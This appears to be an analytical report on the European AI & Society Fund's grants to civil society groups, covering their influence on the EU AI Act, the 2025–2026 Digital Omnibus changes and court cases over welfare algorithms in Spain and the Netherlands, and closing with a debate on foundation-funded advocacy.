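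### What kinds of work the Fund supports

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, is typical of the organisations that work on AI law full time. The Fund gave it €284,000 between April 2021 and June 2024, and another €120,000 for 2026 and 2027. EDRi coordinates the civil society groups that work on the AI Act, and plans to use the new grant to monitor enforcement, support complaints and court cases, and examine AI's environmental costs.

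The European Disability Forum worked in another field before it took up AI. Its first grant, of €185,600, paid for lobbying on accessibility and discrimination, and for teaching its member organisations about AI. The forum found that its members had no money for this work, so it began passing some of its funding on to them. With €160,000 for 2026 and 2027, it will show national disability groups how to use the AI Act's complaints procedures, and will write a guide to AI with young disabled people.

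Some of the Fund's grants pay for work on technical standards. The AI Act leaves much of its detail to standards bodies, and a weak standard could undo a safeguard that campaigners spent years winning. Companies can afford to send engineers to these bodies' many meetings. ANEC, which represents consumers there, received its first grant, of €50,000, in 2021 and has €118,800 for 2026 and 2027. It uses the money to hire AI specialists who comment on draft standards and take part in the committee that writes them.

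ICCL Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, has the largest 2026–2027 grant, at €200,000. Many large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so Irish regulators matter far beyond the country. The unit will press AI regulators and human rights bodies to share information, and it will investigate which AI systems Irish public bodies buy.

The Fund has also supported much smaller and more unusual projects. The European Council of Autistic People received €42,600 to find out what autistic people want AI to be used for. Friends of the Earth Europe and two partners worked with small farmers on digital agriculture. The Croatian trade union Novi Sindikat received €30,000 for a project on platform workers.

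The grant lists for the Fund's open calls from 2020 to 2023 and its renewals for 2026 and 2027 contain no technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. They also contain no projects on catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI or using it to make biological weapons. The subjects the Fund has named for its 2025 rounds are similar to those in the earlier lists.

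Among the Fund's grantees, Algorithm Audit does the work closest to technical safety. The Dutch organisation, which has a €179,400 grant for 2026 and 2027, is developing a way to test whether the chatbots governments use to answer citizens' questions are reliable and treat people fairly.

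## What difference has the money made?

The AI Act is the best test of what difference the money made, because most of the first grantees worked on it and anyone can compare their demands with the final law.

### The campaign for the AI Act

EDRi and Access Now, both grantees, coordinated a coalition of civil society groups during the negotiations. On 30 November 2021 the coalition published its demands in a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The statement mentions 114 organisations, while EDRi's announcement, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), gives 120 including EDRi, perhaps because groups were still signing.

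Ten groups drafted the statement, according to the European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021). Six of them had grants from the Fund at the time: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ANEC, EDRi, the Polish group Panoptykon and PICUM, which works on the rights of undocumented migrants. Two other drafters, the Disability Forum and Fair Trials, received grants a year later. Most of the signatories had no money from the Fund, which then had only about 20 grantees.

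The groups objected to the Act's basic design. Pingen (2022) reported in *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* that they called its way of sorting AI by risk dysfunctional and wanted a more flexible one. They lost that argument early and spent the next two years trying to change what the Act required within each risk category.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) describes how grantees divided the work according to their expertise. EDRi and Access Now ran public campaigns against facial recognition. PICUM helped coordinate a campaign on migration that 200 organisations and academics supported. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) hired a technology specialist who could give legislators the kind of detailed advice they otherwise got mostly from industry.

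The coalition also used its breadth to answer technology companies' argument that emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads feelings from faces or voices, could help autistic people. Access Now and EDRi consulted the Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, which doubted that autistic people needed the software or that it could work. The coalition then included their view in its position.

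Member states were harder to reach than the Parliament because they negotiate largely in private. The Fund's €40,000 grant to the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe helped to arrange a 2023 roundtable where civil society groups could put their case directly to governments. Spain, which was chairing the member states' negotiations at the time, hosted the event. The Fund called it "well-received" but did not link it to any change in the law.

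Spain was already looking for a compromise on fundamental rights impact assessments, one of the coalition's main demands. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* describes a paper of 10 July 2023, ten days into the Spanish presidency, in which Spain asked governments whether they could be flexible about the assessments. The roundtable may have strengthened support for the idea, but it can hardly have put it on the agenda.

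### What the coalition asked for and what it got

The Parliament adopted many of the coalition's demands in its negotiating position of June 2023. Its negotiators then gave up some of them to reach a deal with the member states that December.

| Subject | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Mandatory for organisations that use high-risk AI | Kept, but without a clear duty to prevent the harms identified or to consult the people affected |
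| Complaints | A right to complain about an AI system | Kept, but with no right to be represented |
| Facial recognition in public | Ban on live use and most later use on recordings | Live use partly banned, use on recordings allowed |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education only |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Partial ban |
| Public register | Public authorities must register their use of high-risk AI | Kept, but entries on policing and migration are secret |
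| Migration | Border surveillance and forecasting tools added to the high-risk list | Forecasting tools left off the list |

The final column draws on the coalition's own review, *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), which AlgorithmWatch hosts. The coalition claimed credit for the impact assessments and for making public authorities register the high-risk systems they use. It also welcomed a new requirement that high-risk systems be accessible to people with disabilities.

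Impact assessments are an example of a demand that was met only in a much weaker form. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation must list the risks to people's rights and what it will do if they occur. But the coalition found no explicit duty to judge whether those risks are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. Negotiators also removed a requirement to involve civil society and affected people.

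Industry won an important exemption. A company whose product falls into a high-risk area can now decide for itself that the product is not high-risk and so avoid most of the duties. In return, it had to explain its decision in a public register, unless the product was for police or migration authorities.

Grantees were far more critical of the final AI Act than the Fund was. In Access Now's *The EU AI Act*, Daniel Leufer called the law "littered with concessions to industry lobbying". When the Act became law, EDRi asked whether it put people and human rights at the centre and answered "Not really", though it saw some "silver linings". The Fund reported "significant victories in the final text" in its 2023 annual report.

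These verdicts differ partly because they use different baselines. Access Now compared the Act with the Parliament's much stronger version. The coalition gained a good deal relative to the Commission's original proposal, which had no impact assessments, no right to complain and no ban on emotion recognition. That proposal is the fairer baseline for judging the coalition's influence, though the loopholes matter more to people under police surveillance.

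### How much credit belongs to the Fund

The Fund made its most detailed case for the money's impact in its October 2023 impact report. It is based on written reports that the first 16 grantees submitted in April 2023, before the Parliament voted. All 16 grantees said the money had let them add or expand staff and expertise on AI. The Fund concluded that "a relatively small amount of funding can create substantive change".

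The sums were small. The six grantees that helped draft the 2021 statement received a total of about €1.4 million from April 2021 to mid-2024, or little more than €400,000 a year. The Fund put the technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at €113 million a year. That figure includes lobbying on many other laws, but the grants also paid for work on other subjects.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the Fund. Grantees were reporting to the organisation that would decide whether to renew their grants, so they had an incentive to stress their successes. The Fund also published the report two months before the final deal and counted the Parliament's bans as "tangible victories", but negotiators then cut several of them back.

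The report has no comparison group, although the 16 finalists the Fund rejected in 2020 would make a fairly good one. An evaluator could ask how many of them found money elsewhere and worked on the Act anyway. If most did, the Fund's grants made less difference than the winners' reports suggest.

Established digital rights groups would probably have worked on the Act without the Fund, though perhaps with fewer people. Two-thirds of the Fund's grantees also received money directly from its partner foundations. Access Now attributed its access to decision-makers to years of consistent work. EDRi credited the coalition, telling the Fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". The Fund can claim some of that credit because it paid some of the people who coordinated the coalition.

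Some of the Parliament's changes had other obvious causes. The Fund listed rules for general-purpose AI, which includes models like those behind ChatGPT, among the positions ICCL had advocated. But after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had plenty of reasons to regulate such models without hearing from ICCL.

The evidence on facial recognition is better. According to the Fund, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act, publicly recognised the role of EDRi's and Access Now's campaigns. ICCL's work on technical standards is also easier to trace. ICCL pointed out errors in the Commission's draft instructions to the standards bodies, and the Commission corrected them. The Fund reported that no other organisation had noticed the errors.

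The Fund made the clearest difference to groups that were new to AI. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, said it had learned at meetings with other grantees how important the AI Act was, and had then built an advocacy programme around it. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance had no experience of digital policy before its grant. It later opposed proposals in another EU law, the Digital Services Act, that would have forced sex workers to disclose sensitive information. Legislators dropped the proposals. Without the Fund, these groups might well have stayed out of the debate, but that doesn't mean the AI Act would have looked very different.

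### Two cases about welfare

Outside Brussels, two grantees worked on programs that governments use to decide who gets benefits or whom to investigate.

In Spain, the newsroom Civio spent years trying to obtain the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Source code is the instructions a program follows, so people can read it to check whether the program applies the law correctly. The government refused to release it, citing intellectual property and security. Civio sued, lost in the lower courts and won at the Supreme Court in September 2025.

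The ruling matters beyond electricity bills because other public bodies use the same two arguments to keep their programs secret. Civio plans to use its 2026–2027 grant to apply the ruling's principles to new cases. The Fund deserves only part of the credit, since Civio was already in court before the Fund gave it its first €60,000 in November 2022. But a case this long needs continued funding, and few funders want to wait so many years for a result.

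In the Netherlands, Algorithm Audit took up a problem that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had exposed. The newsroom had found that Rotterdam's system for detecting benefit fraud disproportionately flagged young single mothers who spoke poor Dutch. Some families had their benefits paused after wrongful accusations.

Algorithm Audit, which had a two-year grant of €79,700, tested what a fair version of such a system would look like and discussed the results with others. It then wrote a guide for public bodies that rules out selecting people by certain characteristics or by proxies, which are facts that indirectly reveal those characteristics. A city that stops using ethnicity but still uses a person's district, literacy and number of children may keep investigating mostly the same people.

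The Dutch ministry for digitalisation accepted the guide, according to the European AI & Society Fund, and all 342 Dutch municipalities can use it. This is promising, but municipalities may still ignore the guide. The BOSCO ruling is the firmer achievement because a court can enforce it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, had two main parts. The AI Omnibus amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had started to apply. The Data Omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), along with rules on cookies and on reporting cyber incidents. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

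The Commission had a good practical argument for delaying the high-risk rules. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume it complies with the Act, but those standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI. Member states had also been slow to set up their regulators. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) lists both delays among the governments' reasons for changing the law.

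Businesses also disliked some of the duties themselves. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that companies widely saw the duty to train staff in AI as impractical, especially for small firms. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in general are excessive, and that the Omnibus had only postponed the problem.

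EDRi and its allies replied that the Commission should have provided guidance and money for regulators instead of changing the law. Guidance would have helped, but it could not have given companies the legal certainty of an official standard. Their complaint about the process is more convincing. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) said that the Commission had mainly invited companies to its preparatory meetings and had not properly assessed the effects on fundamental rights. Late standards could justify a delay, but they do not explain why the Commission also wanted less transparency.

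According to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, more than 133 organisations and experts urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. The letter later asked the Parliament and member states to protect the Act's safeguards. The Fund paid for the legal analysis that grantees took into meetings with officials. In January 2026 it gave the Ada Lovelace Institute a two-year grant of €80,000 for EU work that includes the Omnibus, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*.

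The campaigners' main success was keeping the registration requirement for companies that use the exemption industry won in 2024. The Commission wanted to let companies exempt their own products without registering them, so regulators would not have known which companies to ask for an explanation. The Parliament and the member states both rejected this proposal, and ECNL credited civil society with stopping it. But the public entry no longer has to give the reason for the exemption or list the countries where the product is on sale, which makes it much less useful to journalists and campaigners.

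Campaigners also helped defend the fundamental rights impact assessments, which some companies wanted to abolish. Organisations may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that some will treat this as permission to skip the wider questions.

On most other points they lost:

- The main high-risk rules, covering areas such as hiring, education and policing, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.
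- AI in industrial machinery moves from the Act's high-risk rules to separate machinery law, after pressure from industry and the German government.
- Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.
- Simpler paperwork, previously for small and medium-sized firms, extends to companies with up to 750 employees.
- Companies may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in a wider range of AI systems.

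The delay may also have a lasting effect, because systems on the market before December 2027 can avoid the full rules unless their makers substantially change them. This gives companies a reason to release products early.

In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi asked the European Parliament to reject the agreement that negotiators had reached on 7 May. In a longer accompanying analysis, nine organisations, at least five of which had received money from the Fund, warned against "presenting limited damage control as victories". Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), six days before the main high-risk rules would have started.

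The Data Omnibus is still under negotiation, and ECNL considers it the bigger threat. The Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal if the company holding it could not identify anyone from it. The AI Act takes terms such as "profiling" from the GDPR, so a company could claim that it holds no personal data, does no profiling, and is therefore also exempt from parts of the AI Act.

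The member states rejected that change when they agreed on their position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called their retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Privacy advocates were also dissatisfied. Rudl wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the governments' version would still weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who presented the position, defended it as offering simpler rules with high standards of privacy (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The governments still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

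### Should foundations pay for advocacy?

A sceptic could accept that the grants worked and still object that the Fund's partner foundations help decide which groups have the staff to influence European law. Voters did not choose these foundations, several of which are American, and cannot remove them.

Defenders of foundation funding usually argue that companies have far more money and are also unelected. That is a good reason to want a counterweight, especially when the Commission consults mainly with business. It is also hard to see who else would pay. Undocumented migrants, for example, cannot vote in European elections and are unlikely to finance a Brussels office through membership fees. But none of this means that foundations choose the right groups, so it matters that the Fund publishes its grants.

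A joint statement with many signatures can also make a position look more independent of its donors than it is. The Fund has complained that policymakers might take the Future of Life Institute for civil society as a whole, and a critic could say the same of a coalition whose leading members share a funder. This criticism applies only partly to the 2021 statement, because most of its signatories had no grant, although most of the people who wrote it worked for groups that did.

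Critics could also say that the Fund supports work on the harms of AI but none on the drawbacks of regulating it. Medical technology companies argue that the AI Act could delay life-saving products, and Health Action International used its grant partly to rebut them. If the companies are right, patients will be harmed. The Fund can answer that industry has ample means to make this case itself, and that the European Patients' Forum, another grantee, taught its members about the benefits of medical AI as well as the risks.

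Because grantees don't answer to voters or customers, they can defend unpopular people. The AI Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi and its partners supported the aim but warned that loose wording could also affect sex workers and lawful sexual material, a point few politicians would want to make shortly before a vote.
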